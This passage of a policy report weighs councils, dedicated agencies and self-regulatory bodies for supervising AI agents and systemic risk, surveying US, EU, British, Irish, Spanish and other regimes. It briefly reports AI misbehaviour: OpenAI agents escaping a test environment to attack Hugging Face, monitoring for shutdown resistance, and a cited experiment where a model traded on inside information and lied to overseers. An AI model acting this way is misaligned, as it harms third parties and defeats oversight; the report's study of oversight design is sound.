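The government already has the beginnings of a specialist AI body in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. In a June 2026 policy paper, OpenAI argued that the centre has the core expertise to build federal oversight around. Thomas agrees and would turn part of the centre into the supervisor of the self-regulatory organisation. The new supervisor would coordinate between agencies and test frontier models before release. It would stay in the Commerce Department but leave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets standards and does not regulate. The centre's work on standards, international coordination and foreign AI would remain at the institute.

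Thomas prefers this option largely because he considers the alternatives worse. A new agency would be free of old habits, but it would be the hardest to get through Congress and could take years to set up. The Energy Department has no regulatory culture. Committees of several agencies, such as FSOC, have "proved cumbersome". The Commerce Department tends to favour industry, but he expects any supervisor, wherever it sits, to reflect the views of the party in power.

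Proposals also differ on where to house the body. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025 would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department within 90 days of becoming law. Developers would have to take part before deploying an advanced system and would face fines of at least $1 million for each day in violation, according to the text on congress.wiki. Strict rules therefore do not require a new agency, because an existing department can regulate model providers directly if Congress gives it enough legal power.

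### The case for a dedicated body

The members of a council all have other jobs. A banking regulator who sits on an AI council will still be responsible mainly for banks, and may give little attention to a danger that starts in software and reaches banks last. The head of an AI agency would have no other mandate and could not leave the problem to someone else. Companies, which now risk conflicting demands from several authorities, would also have a single one to consult.

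A dedicated body could also enforce its own decisions, whereas FSOC and the ESRB have to rely on other regulators. An AI department could refuse to approve a model, and a self-regulatory organisation could make a developer repeat its tests. Casar has argued that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments that reflect the companies' own tolerance for risk.

A regulator with direct power may still hesitate to use it, as American bank supervisors did before the bank failures of 2023. An AI agency could do the same when the companies it supervises are growing fast and nothing has yet gone wrong.

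### The case against, with replies

Any dedicated body risks capture, because an agency that deals with only a few companies may come to share their views. It would need their technical knowledge, and its staff might hope to work for them later. A council is less at risk because its members supervise many industries, some of which buy AI and would suffer from its failures. Supporters of a self-regulatory organisation reply that every form of regulation faces this danger and that an independent majority on the board provides a check. An independent majority seems worth having, but FSOC's broader membership is a more natural check.

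Concentrating power in one office also makes it easier to misuse. The secretary of a Department of AI could lower the threshold for "advanced" AI to stop a critic's company, or raise it so far that the rules covered nobody. FSOC's guidance has shifted with the party in the White House, even though several agency heads vote on it. Supporters can answer that Congress could write the threshold into law. That would make it harder to manipulate, but also harder to update as models change.

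Opponents of a licensing agency often point to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 2012 it approved the construction of new American reactors for the first time since 1978, and critics blame its caution for much of that gap. Officials have reason to be cautious, because they take the blame for approving a dangerous product, while few people notice the benefits lost to a refusal. The usual reply is that electricity companies had stopped ordering reactors as costs rose and demand grew more slowly than they expected. The comparison is still a fair warning about the Sanders and Casar bill, which would require government approval for each advanced system. It applies much less to a body that sets limits on how companies use agents and checks compliance afterwards.

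Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974 by breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. The Commerce Department could face a similar conflict if it supervised AI safety, because its traditional job is to promote American industry.

Some people who want stronger rules also think the Sanders and Casar bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". The choice of institution is separate from the choice of policy, since Congress could create an AI agency without banning anything or have existing agencies enforce a ban.

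### Would any of these bodies watch interacting agents?

Most of the proposed bodies would test individual models for dangerous capabilities, the microprudential approach that Mehta criticises. Even an agency with complete power over model providers could miss failures that arise from interactions between agents.

The plan from Hassabis and Google is the narrowest. A review in the thirty days before release can show whether a model can deceive people or attack a computer network, but not how many payment systems will rely on it a year later or how its agents will respond to agents from other companies. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that a one-time certificate fails for systems that change between measurements. The problem is worse for a population of agents, because the population can change even when every model in it stays the same.

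The Sanders and Casar bill would go further, since the department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle. Sanders has also warned that AI could endanger the global financial system. But the sponsors' summary describes monitoring for capabilities of individual systems, such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. A thousand purchasing agents could make the same mistake at once even if none had such a capability. The department might still learn which models run the most agents through the secretary's access to data centres, if it chose to collect that information.

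Too little is public about the Bessent plan to judge what its tests would have covered. The Wall Street firms behind it were mainly worried about cyberattacks, which can spread from one institution to many, so they might have pressed for tests of weaknesses that institutions share.

Orynbayev's argument starts from an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. He fears that another such event could set off a wider economic crisis, but the remedies he proposes are audits and fines for individual companies. These might prevent the first failure but would do little to stop it spreading.

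Under Thomas's proposal, each developer would appoint safety officers, who would form a committee across companies and report new risks directly to the board. Thomas borrows the idea from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the power grid. He does not discuss interacting agents, but if officers at two companies noticed their agents failing in similar ways, they could compare their findings through the committee.

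The electricity grid is a better precedent for agents than securities brokerage. A fault at one electricity company can cut off its neighbours' customers, so the industry's rules have to protect the whole network. They apply to the companies that operate the grid as well as those that generate power. Equivalent rules for AI would also cover the banks, hospitals and retailers that run large numbers of agents, but Thomas's threshold includes only companies with very large models.

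Congress could widen any of these bodies' tasks without changing their legal form. It could require developers to report how many agents run on each model and in which industries, and the body could run simulations with agents from several companies before they meet in real markets. With Thomas's power to request rules, a supervisor could also ask for a standard on introducing model updates in stages, so that a faulty update did not reach every agent on the same day. The standard would bind developers, but a hospital's own regulator would still decide whether the hospital had to keep a second model in reserve.

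## How have governments divided the oversight of AI so far?

Most governments that have assigned oversight of AI have given it to existing regulators. Britain did so in 2023, and most EU member states are doing the same under the AI Act of 2024. Spain has created an agency for AI, and Poland plans one. In the United States, an existing department forced a company to withdraw two models in June 2026.

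These cases are mainly useful for judging how long each form of oversight takes to set up and who is subject to its powers. They are weaker evidence on systemic risk, because nearly all the powers concern a single product or model, and several of the bodies only started work in summer 2026.

| Government | Who oversees AI | Legal powers | When they could first act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Existing regulators, each in its own field | Those they already had | At once, in 2023 |
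| Spain | A new agency, alongside sectoral authorities | Enforce the AI Act on products | Agency created in 2023, designation still pending in spring 2026 |
| Ireland | 15 existing bodies and a central office | The bodies enforce, the office coordinates | Bodies named in 2025, office set up on 31 July 2026 |
| European Union | The AI Office, part of the Commission | Inspect and restrict general-purpose models, and fine their providers | 2 August 2026 |
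| India | A group of ministries and regulators | Coordination only | Proposed in November 2025 |
| Brazil | The data protection authority, leading sectoral regulators | Full powers where no other regulator has them | Depends on a bill the Senate passed in December 2024 |
| United States | The Commerce Department | Export controls | Used in June 2026 |

### Britain's existing regulators

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It set out five principles, including safety and fairness, and asked each regulator to apply them in its own field. The principles had no legal force. Regulators could start immediately with their existing powers, but they gained no new ones. The white paper also planned a central function within government to assess AI risks across the economy. That is close to a systemic supervisor's task of detecting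 a build-up of risk, but the function could not make regulators respond.

In November 2023 and again in March 2025, Lord Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced a private member's bill to create an AI Authority. Such bills rarely become law without the government's support. The authority would mostly coordinate existing regulators. It would look for gaps between their responsibilities, align their approaches and monitor risks across the economy. It would resemble a council with a permanent staff more than the agencies proposed in the United States.

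The Labour government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025. Regulators continued to issue their own guidance in 2026, as the FCA did for agents. Reed and colleagues find that the British regimes for online platforms, data protection and finance are all aimed at the organisations that use AI. Each regime relies on people in those organisations to foresee what could go wrong and prevent it. Agents make this harder because they choose their own means of reaching a goal and may recruit other agents to help.

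Relying on existing regulators can still produce strong rules for a specific product. For example, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up certification for self-driving vehicles and includes what is effectively a driving test. Unlike a vehicle, a general-purpose agent that orders supplies for a hospital one day and moves money the next has no obvious regulator and no obvious thing to test.

### Who enforces the EU's AI Act

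The AI Act splits oversight between the EU and its member states. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, the kind companies build agents on. National authorities supervise AI systems, including products built with those models. Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market, and one notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify some of them.

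Market surveillance authorities can inspect a provider's documents, data sets and source code, require corrections and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. FSOC and the ESRB cannot themselves do any of this to a company.

EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that only Denmark and Lithuania had done so in law by then. By 17 June 2026, nine states had named both kinds of authority, according to a count by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. Another twelve had published plans or named one authority, and six had named none.

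Official lists are less complete. In March 2026 the Commission listed contact points for only eight of the 27 states, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) noted, and three of the eight were still awaiting a final national decision. Denmark and Finland were missing, although both had passed the necessary laws. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper report from August, says Denmark still had no national supervisor, whereas the Future of Life Institute lists three under a 2025 Danish law. The report concerned new EU rules on labelling AI content, so it may have meant that nobody was yet in charge of those rules.

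### Did the choice of form cause the delays?

The number of authorities does not seem to have much affected whether a state finished. Of the nine states that had finished by June 2026, four (Cyprus, Hungary, Italy and Lithuania) gave market surveillance to a single body and five divided it among several.

Sorting the countries differently makes centralised systems look slower. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) classes 67% of 30 European jurisdictions as federated, meaning that they divide enforcement among existing sectoral authorities, and eight (26.7%) as centralised. Only one of those eight, Malta, was among the nine that had finished. But the classification is questionable, because it treats Italy, which has one market surveillance authority, as federated and the Netherlands, whose draft law names ten, as centralised. If the four states with a single body were counted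 as centralised, centralised systems would look faster, with five of twelve finished, compared with four of fourteen federated ones.

Whether a body is new may matter more. All nine states that had finished relied on existing bodies for market surveillance, while Spain and Poland, which chose bodies dedicated to AI, had not finished. But 16 other states had not finished either, and most of those with published plans also intended to use existing bodies, so the delays in Spain and Poland are weak evidence that new bodies take longer.

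Pinto attributes the delays to disputes over powers, slow legislation and national politics. In France, ministries and regulators reportedly spent months dividing up responsibilities, and the resulting plan involves 17 market surveillance authorities, many with overlapping mandates. Luxembourg's government had sent its bill to parliament well before the deadline, but parliament was still examining it. Germany held early elections. Disputes over powers seem likely to affect a council more, because there are more bodies to satisfy. Slow legislation is more of a problem for a new agency, which may not exist until a law passes.

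### Spain's agency and Ireland's fifteen authorities

Spain created a dedicated agency, the Spanish Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency, in 2023, about two years before the EU deadline. The agency is autonomous but attached to the digital ministry. It acts as a market surveillance authority and as Spain's contact point, but shares oversight with other authorities that supervise AI in their own sectors.

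The agency got an early start, but in spring 2026 the Commission still marked its designation as pending, and in June the choice of a notifying authority was still only a proposal in a draft law. An agency can usefully hire staff and prepare before its powers are settled, but the date of its creation is weak evidence of when it can compel a company to do anything.

Ireland, by contrast, named 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities in 2025, using a ministerial regulation instead of a new act. In September all 15 joined a national committee on implementation, which was effectively a council of regulators. A minister described it as a vital forum for collaboration, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2025).

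Ireland set up its central office later, under the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act, which the president signed on 21 July 2026. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2026) describes the AI Office of Ireland as an independent statutory body. It was established on 31 July, the date set by the department's *SI No 404 of 2026* (2026). Its planned tasks include coordinating the 15 authorities and giving them access to shared technical experts, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI office to be central authority for EU act* (2025). The office is also supposed to promote innovation and adoption, so it could face the same conflict of interest as the US Commerce Department.

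In the Offaly Independent's *Government announce Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), the enterprise minister, Peter Burke, said the 2026 legislation gave the authorities "the investigative and sanctions tools they need". The 15 bodies therefore seem to have been responsible for AI for most of a year without all the enforcement powers they needed.

The law firm Matheson expects the government to make the AI Office a market surveillance authority too (*Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law*, 2026). Ireland would then have a central regulator working alongside sectoral ones, much like Spain. It is too early to say which country's system works better, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's most demanding rules, those for high-risk systems, until December 2027 and, for some products, August 2028.

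### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office is the EU's nearest equivalent to a dedicated agency, but it is part of a Commission department and uses that department's staff. The rules for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the powers to enforce them a year later. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

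Unlike financial supervisors, the AI Office has direct power over model providers. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can alert it if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Companies that build on a model can also complain to it if the provider breaks the rules on documentation or cybersecurity, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). Similar complaints from banks, hospitals and retailers could be an early sign of a weakness they all share. Because the AI Office can act on these alerts and complaints itself, the EU has a better chance of closing the gap between discovery and action than a council that can only pass on warnings.

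But the AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense, to mean large-scale dangers from the capabilities of a very powerful model. This can include the model's wide reach, but the duties fall on each provider separately. This arrangement does not clearly task the Office with studying how agents built on several companies' models behave together.

An early incident exposed another weakness in the EU's AI Act. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, the EU learned of it from a company blog post, according to Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act. The Act's enforcement powers were not yet in effect. Even if they had been, the Act generally exempts testing before release, so the case fell into a grey area, according to *New York Times* reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).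 The incident suggests that an agent under test can do damage outside the company testing it, so a supervisor of systemic risk would need power over at least some tests.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Axel Voss, a conservative member of the European Parliament, had already complained that enforcement fell short of what he wanted. That may be a fair criticism of the EU's pace, but two or three months of enforcement is too short to judge the institution itself.

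### India and Brazil

India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 propose a group of ministries and regulators, advised by a committee of experts. The guidelines are not law, so the group would have to rely on its members' existing powers. This is the simplest form of council, and it is quick to set up because it needs no new statute.

Brazil has proposed a mixed system. A bill passed by the Senate in December 2024 would put the data protection authority in charge of a national system of regulators. Sectoral regulators would keep their own fields, and the data protection authority would have full powers over any activity they don't cover. The bill also needed approval from the Chamber of Deputies.

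That default rule is worth copying because it would ensure supervision of activities that nobody thought of when dividing up the work. It is less helpful when agents in several supervised sectors depend on the same model, because each regulator would be responsible only for its own sector. The bill would still need to assign someone to act on the risk as a whole.

### The US Commerce Department's intervention

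On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It directed federal agencies to strengthen their cybersecurity and set up a voluntary process for developers of the most advanced models, as Duque (2026) explains in *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing*. Developers could give the government confidential access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to the commentary *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. The order explicitly stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

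Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones.

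OpenAI came under pressure too. On 26 June it confirmed that it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration may not have needed a formal order, because OpenAI had just seen it use a binding power against a competitor, which would have made a request much harder to refuse.

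The episode is the best evidence so far that an existing department can take quick, binding action against a model provider without a new law. But the department used a power that Congress designed to control exports. That power suits a model that foreigners might misuse and is a poor fit for problems such as American payment agents all making the same mistake.

There was also no settled procedure, so a company in Anthropic's position could not look up what it had to prove or how long the review would take. Thomas writes that informal negotiations ended both restrictions, and that neither the developers nor, apparently, the government thought this approach was working. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that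 the framework is voluntary in name only. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

Officials may have good reasons to keep some tests secret, since publishing them could help attackers or let developers train models to pass them. Those reasons do not justify hiding who makes the decision, what standard applies or how a company can appeal. Stratfor objects that limits on releases and exports could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

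With AI agents, this power may be more dangerous when used on an older model. Fable 5 had only just come out, so few organisations can have depended on it. If the government suddenly withdrew a model that had been running agents in banks and hospitals for a year, those agents would all stop on the same day, and the order would cause the kind of failure that a systemic supervisor is supposed to prevent. To withdraw such a model safely, the government would have to know who was using it and whether they had a replacement ready.

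## Which form brings the needed expertise?

Before withdrawing a model that ran agents in banks and hospitals, officials would need three kinds of knowledge. The first is how each sector works, for example how long a hospital can manage without its ordering agents. The second is how AI models and agents behave, including whether a replacement model is likely to have the same fault. The third is how failures spread between sectors, such as from a bank's payment agents to suppliers waiting to be paid. A council and a dedicated agency would each start with some of this knowledge and have to acquire the rest.

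| Form | How a sector works | How models and agents behave | How failures travel between sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | Has it for every sector with a seat | Must acquire it | Has the pieces but must combine them |
| Committee with a power of direction | Has it for its own sector, such as finance | Must acquire most of it | Must acquire it beyond its own sector |
| Dedicated agency | Must acquire or borrow it | Can build it, given enough money and access | Must acquire it |
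| Self-regulatory organisation | Must acquire it | Can draw on its members' staff | Must acquire it |

### The rules the Federal Reserve never finished

The Federal Reserve never finished adapting its bank rules to the insurers that FSOC designated. Banks have to guard against depositors withdrawing their money at short notice, which most insurance customers cannot do so easily. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Federal Reserve could therefore never explain clearly what good the stricter regime would do, while insurers could argue that designation was a backdoor to federal control of an industry that Congress had left to the states.

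The insurance specialists on FSOC could not make up for this, because the Federal Reserve had to write the rules. Politics may also have contributed, since the council began releasing firms before the rules were ready. But the case suggests that sector knowledge helps most when the people drafting the rules have it.

An AI agency could easily make a similar mistake. A rule that a person must approve every large order might suit a retailer's purchasing agents but delay urgent supplies at a hospital. A council would leave the rule for hospitals to the health regulator. An agency that regulated only model providers could avoid much of the problem, but it would need help from sectoral regulators if it also told hospitals or banks how to use agents.

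### Who can hire people who understand AI?

Regulators compete with the companies they supervise for a small pool of AI specialists. In 2024 a House of Commons inquiry worried that British regulators were "under-resourced compared to the finance that major developers can command", according to Professional Security's *MPs on AI*. Financial firms also complain of a shortage of skilled AI staff, according to OSFI's *FIFAI II*, an account of an October 2025 workshop co-hosted by Canada's banking supervisor.

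Thomas uses about $1 million a year as a benchmark for the pay of a high-quality AI engineer. If a dozen regulators each tried to hire a team at that price, most would probably end up with one or two people. Pooling specialists in one body makes more sense, as the United States and Britain have done for testing models.

The American body is the Commerce Department's testing centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At Thomas's benchmark, that would pay for ten engineers and leave nothing for computing power. FSOC's research office had $119 million and the equivalent of 162 full-time employees in fiscal year 2024.

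The centre has also had trouble keeping its leaders. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The centre has stopped publishing its research. Former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think the arrangement could bring the centre more influence and money. The administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

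A law could make the centre more secure. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to give the centre a statutory basis and authorise funding. But FSOC's research office already has a statutory basis and its own source of money, and it has still been unstable. Its budget roughly doubled between 2019 and 2024, there are now plans to cut its staff, and it has had no permanent director since 2022.

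Britain's AI Security Institute has done better, attracting top technical staff despite paying less than the private sector, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). It has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and several other national institutes use its testing software. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The pay gap is therefore a serious handicap but does not make recruitment impossible. The chance to work on unreleased models probably helps attract staff.

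An industry-funded body could close more of the gap. Congress could exempt a government agency from federal pay scales, but Thomas argues that in practice it does not let civil servants earn $1 million. A self-regulatory organisation could pay that much and borrow specialists from its members. Borrowed staff would bring up-to-date knowledge, but they might hesitate to write rules that hurt the employers they will return to. Thomas proposes having permanent staff who report to the organisation's board and confining the borrowed specialists to the committees that draft rules.

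### Why access matters as much as staff

Even excellent engineers can learn only a limited amount from a model that is already on sale. If they test it before release, they may find a fault before thousands of companies build agents on it. With the developer's help, they can also test versions without the usual safeguards, to see what the model would do if those safeguards failed. A supervisor of systemic risk would need access to several developers' models at once, to see how agents built on them behave together.

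In the United States and Britain, each company still grants this access at its own discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

The British institute's access proved fragile in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released new models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites *Politico* reporting that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and called the request standard policy for new frontier models. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the administration later dropped the request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. During that time, the institute could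 make little use of its expertise to test those models before their public release.

In November, MPs listed the lack of legal power over model access among ten gaps in British AI policy. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) also warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents or act when public testers disagree with their safety assessments. The government had earlier promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, but with the stated aim of strengthening its voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

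A dedicated agency is the natural body to compel access to models, and the EU's AI Office has been able to inspect them since August 2026. A self-regulatory organisation could make testing a condition of release once a law required developers to join. A council or committee like those in finance could do neither, though it could encourage banks to seek testing rights from their suppliers.

Legal power would also be less useful in some countries than in others. The MPs point out that most of the leading models are developed by American and Chinese companies, which are outside Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, but a company might stay out of the market instead, or its own government might forbid it to comply.

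Some experts want the testers to have no role in enforcement. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that becoming a regulator would threaten the British testing institute's standing as a trusted, independent technical body. Developers may speak more freely to testers who cannot fine them. But Parliament could require companies to give the institute access and leave the penalties to another body. This would preserve some of the trust without making access depend on the companies' goodwill.

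The Council on Foreign Relations warns that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would be among the world's most valuable espionage targets. It could not share its findings freely with every member of a large council, so regulators without the necessary clearances might receive only a summary of the danger they are supposed to address.

### Seeing how failures travel

Nobody yet understands well how an AI failure would spread between sectors. Even within finance, regulators had no overview of the whole market in structured credit (bundles of loans resold to investors) before 2008. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) attributes this partly to rules that kept data in separate authorities, and notes that barriers to sharing data can exist even between departments of one central bank.

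A council has an advantage because each member knows its own sector. A health regulator may know that hospitals use agents to order medicines, and a bank regulator may know which models run payment agents. But if the hospital and payment agents depend on the same model, somebody has to notice and work out what would happen if it failed. That takes permanent staff who study the connections between sectors, because regulators who meet a few times a year can't do it.

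Participants in the Canadian workshop suggested using AI to map in real time which institutions depend on which suppliers. They also wanted supervisors to track the growth of agents, especially those deployed by companies outside financial regulation. The map would have gaps unless AI suppliers provided data. The organisers asked what would most strengthen resilience against third-party risks and allowed two answers. Legislation on AI service providers was chosen by 52% of participants, common testing and certification by 44%, and mandatory incident reporting by only 4%. That last result seems surprisingly low, because reports of real failures are among the few sources that show how one failure leads to another.

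An agency with power over model providers could use the providers' customer records to find which customers depend on the same model. But it would still need those customers or their regulators to explain which activities would stop if the model stopped working.

### Supervisors with AI systems of their own

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that financial authorities will also need AI to follow a crisis that AI is driving. In a sell-off, the first banks to sell get the best prices and the last may fail, so each has reason to hurry. AI systems can process the same news and act on it almost at once, so a panic that used to take days or weeks could take minutes or hours.

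The same systems could make markets calmer in ordinary times by absorbing small shocks quickly. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, worry that supervisors would see the calm and conclude that AI had made finance safer. A central bank that is known to be unprepared makes a crisis more likely, because banks' systems would take the likely official response into account, and selling early is more rational if a slow rescue looks likely.

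They propose several tools:

- Direct links would let a supervisor's AI ask each bank's AI how it would react to a given shock. The supervisor could combine the answers to see whether all the banks would sell together.
- Authorities could train a shared model by a method called federated learning. Each authority trains the model on its own computers and shares only the resulting weights, the numbers that determine how the model works, instead of the underlying data.
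- Central banks could set up emergency lending that starts automatically when market indicators cross agreed thresholds.

The links are the most original idea and perhaps the easiest to defeat. A bank's system might give a reassuring answer and then behave differently under pressure. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves describe an experiment in which a language model, told to maximise profits and obey securities law, traded on inside information and lied about it to its overseers. Authorities also could not treat the weights shared in federated learning as harmless, because researchers have recovered some training data from neural networks.

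A more basic difficulty is that AI has few crises to learn from. A typical rich country has a systemic banking crisis in about one year out of 43, and each differs from the last. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that AI will therefore be least reliable when the decisions matter most. They argue that authorities need AI to keep up with a crisis, even if it cannot predict one. That seems persuasive for monitoring, but less so for automatic lending, where a badly chosen trigger could commit public money by mistake.

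For finance, a committee inside a central bank is the best candidate to run these tools, because the bank already has market data and can lend in an emergency. Federated learning would suit a council, since the members could keep their own data, but the council would need a strong technical office to build and maintain the shared model. A dedicated agency could develop simulations of agents from different companies and offer them to every regulator. However, it would have no money to lend, and sectors outside finance often have no equivalent to emergency lending. In a hospital, the best automatic response might be to switch to a backup model, and the agency would need the health regulator's help to design that switch safely.

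Danielsson and Uthemann expect central banks to buy most of their AI from commercial suppliers, since models they can run themselves are probably less capable. If supervisors use the same model as the banks, they may miss the same risks and recognise a danger only once the crisis has begun. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest running several systems from different suppliers, trained on different data.

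### Does a council's variety protect it from groupthink?

A council's varied membership could protect it from shared blind spots. A medicines regulator and a bank supervisor have different training and worry about different failures, whereas the staff of an AI agency might come from the same few companies and share assumptions about which risks are serious. FSOC's critics would reply that a council that works by consensus can't act until its most reluctant member agrees.

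Both claims can be right, because finding a danger is different from agreeing on what to do about it. If ten members each have an independent 20% chance of noticing a new danger, the chance that at least one notices is 89%. If each then has an independent 80% chance of supporting a sensible remedy, the chance of adopting it is 11% when all ten must agree, but 88% when seven votes are enough. Real members influence one another, so the actual figures would differ, but requiring unanimity loses much of the benefit of having varied members.

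FSOC's long lists of threats and mostly undemanding recommendations fit this reasoning fairly well. The Congressional Research Service concedes such recommendations may help prevent gaps and duplication, but finds they have not created "a sense of urgency". By contrast, when FSOC voted on designating particular firms, the council could still act even though some members dissented. A formal vote on a specific measure seems to reveal disagreement that a jointly written report can hide.

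The Dodd-Frank Act also gives members a way to disagree in writing. Each year every voting member must either state that the council, the government and the private sector are taking all reasonable steps to protect financial stability, or say what further steps are needed. An AI council could ask each regulator a narrower question that would be harder to answer with a general assurance, such as whether its sector could keep working if its most widely used model failed.

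However, variety among regulators would not make up for missing AI knowledge, because ten regulators who do not understand agents can all overlook the same flaw. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore want people with AI expertise on financial stability committees as well as among the staff. Thomas thinks the board of an AI regulator needs members who are fluent in AI but chosen mainly for their judgement and willingness to challenge companies. His advice would also suit a council, since an expert who spots a flaw in a popular model still has to persuade the other members to act while the firms they supervise are making money from it.

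## Which gaps and turf conflicts does each form leave?

A regulator that thinks a model is dangerous may have no authority over it, or may share authority over it with another regulator that disagrees. Jurisdictions overlap when two or more regulators can claim the same matter, and there is a gap when none can or none will. Gersen (2011) points out in *Designing Agencies* that overlaps and gaps are closely related, because a law that leaves it unclear whether two agencies have authority may also leave it unclear whether either does.

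Overlap is common in the United States, where the average law gives power to almost three executive agencies, according to a count by Farhang and Yaver cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, distinguish four ways agencies share authority. The American examples below are theirs, and the last column gives a possible equivalent for AI agents.

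| How agencies share authority | American example | Possible case with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Several have the same function | Two agencies enforce antitrust law | Two financial regulators examine the same bank's trading agents |
| Each has a similar function in its own area | One agency covers most food, another covers meat and poultry | Health and energy regulators each write rules for purchasing agents |
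| Agencies with different missions must cooperate | Police and land managers both work on border security | A bank supervisor wants an agent's records kept, and a privacy regulator wants them deleted |
| All must approve | Several agencies must agree to a power line on federal land | An agent that orders and pays for medicines needs approval from two regulators |

The second arrangement matters most for systemic risk. Freeman and Rossi warn that it can worsen that risk when authority is badly fragmented and no agency is responsible for the whole. When they wrote, 15 federal agencies had a role in American food safety, with 71 agreements among them. Government auditors had found in 2008 that oversight was inconsistent and coordination ineffective.

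### Why agencies defend some powers and neglect others

Agencies resist losing authority partly because their budgets depend on it. Freeman and Rossi add that congressional committees do not want to lose an agency they oversee, and that the groups that benefit from an agency's work will lobby for its survival. Jason Marisam's *Duplicative Delegations* (Administrative Law Review, 2011) gives a less cynical reason, which is that officials may find it easier to run an agency and motivate its staff when it has tasks that no other agency performs.

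But agencies do not always want more power, since new territory can bring controversy and conflict with other agencies. Gersen describes the evidence for "empire building" as mixed and gives examples of agencies that denied having authority. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once insisted that it had none over greenhouse gases, and the Food and Drug Administration said the same about tobacco for many years before it reversed its position.

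Marisam finds that agencies with overlapping powers mostly avoid duplication by declining to use some of them. This is often sensible, as when the federal railway regulator dropped some proposed workplace safety standards because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) already had similar ones. The danger is that each agency leaves the matter to the other, which can leave a gap even where their powers overlap. When campaigners sued OSHA to make it protect hospital workers from ethylene oxide, a harmful chemical, OSHA argued that the matter belonged to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 1983 because the EPA had apparently done little or nothing about the problem in hospitals.

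Something similar could easily happen with AI agents. Financial regulators have good reason to defend their authority over banks, including the agents that banks use, but much less reason to volunteer to investigate a fault in a model that hospitals and retailers also use. The investigation would be expensive, and they would share the blame if they failed.

### When is duplication worth its cost?

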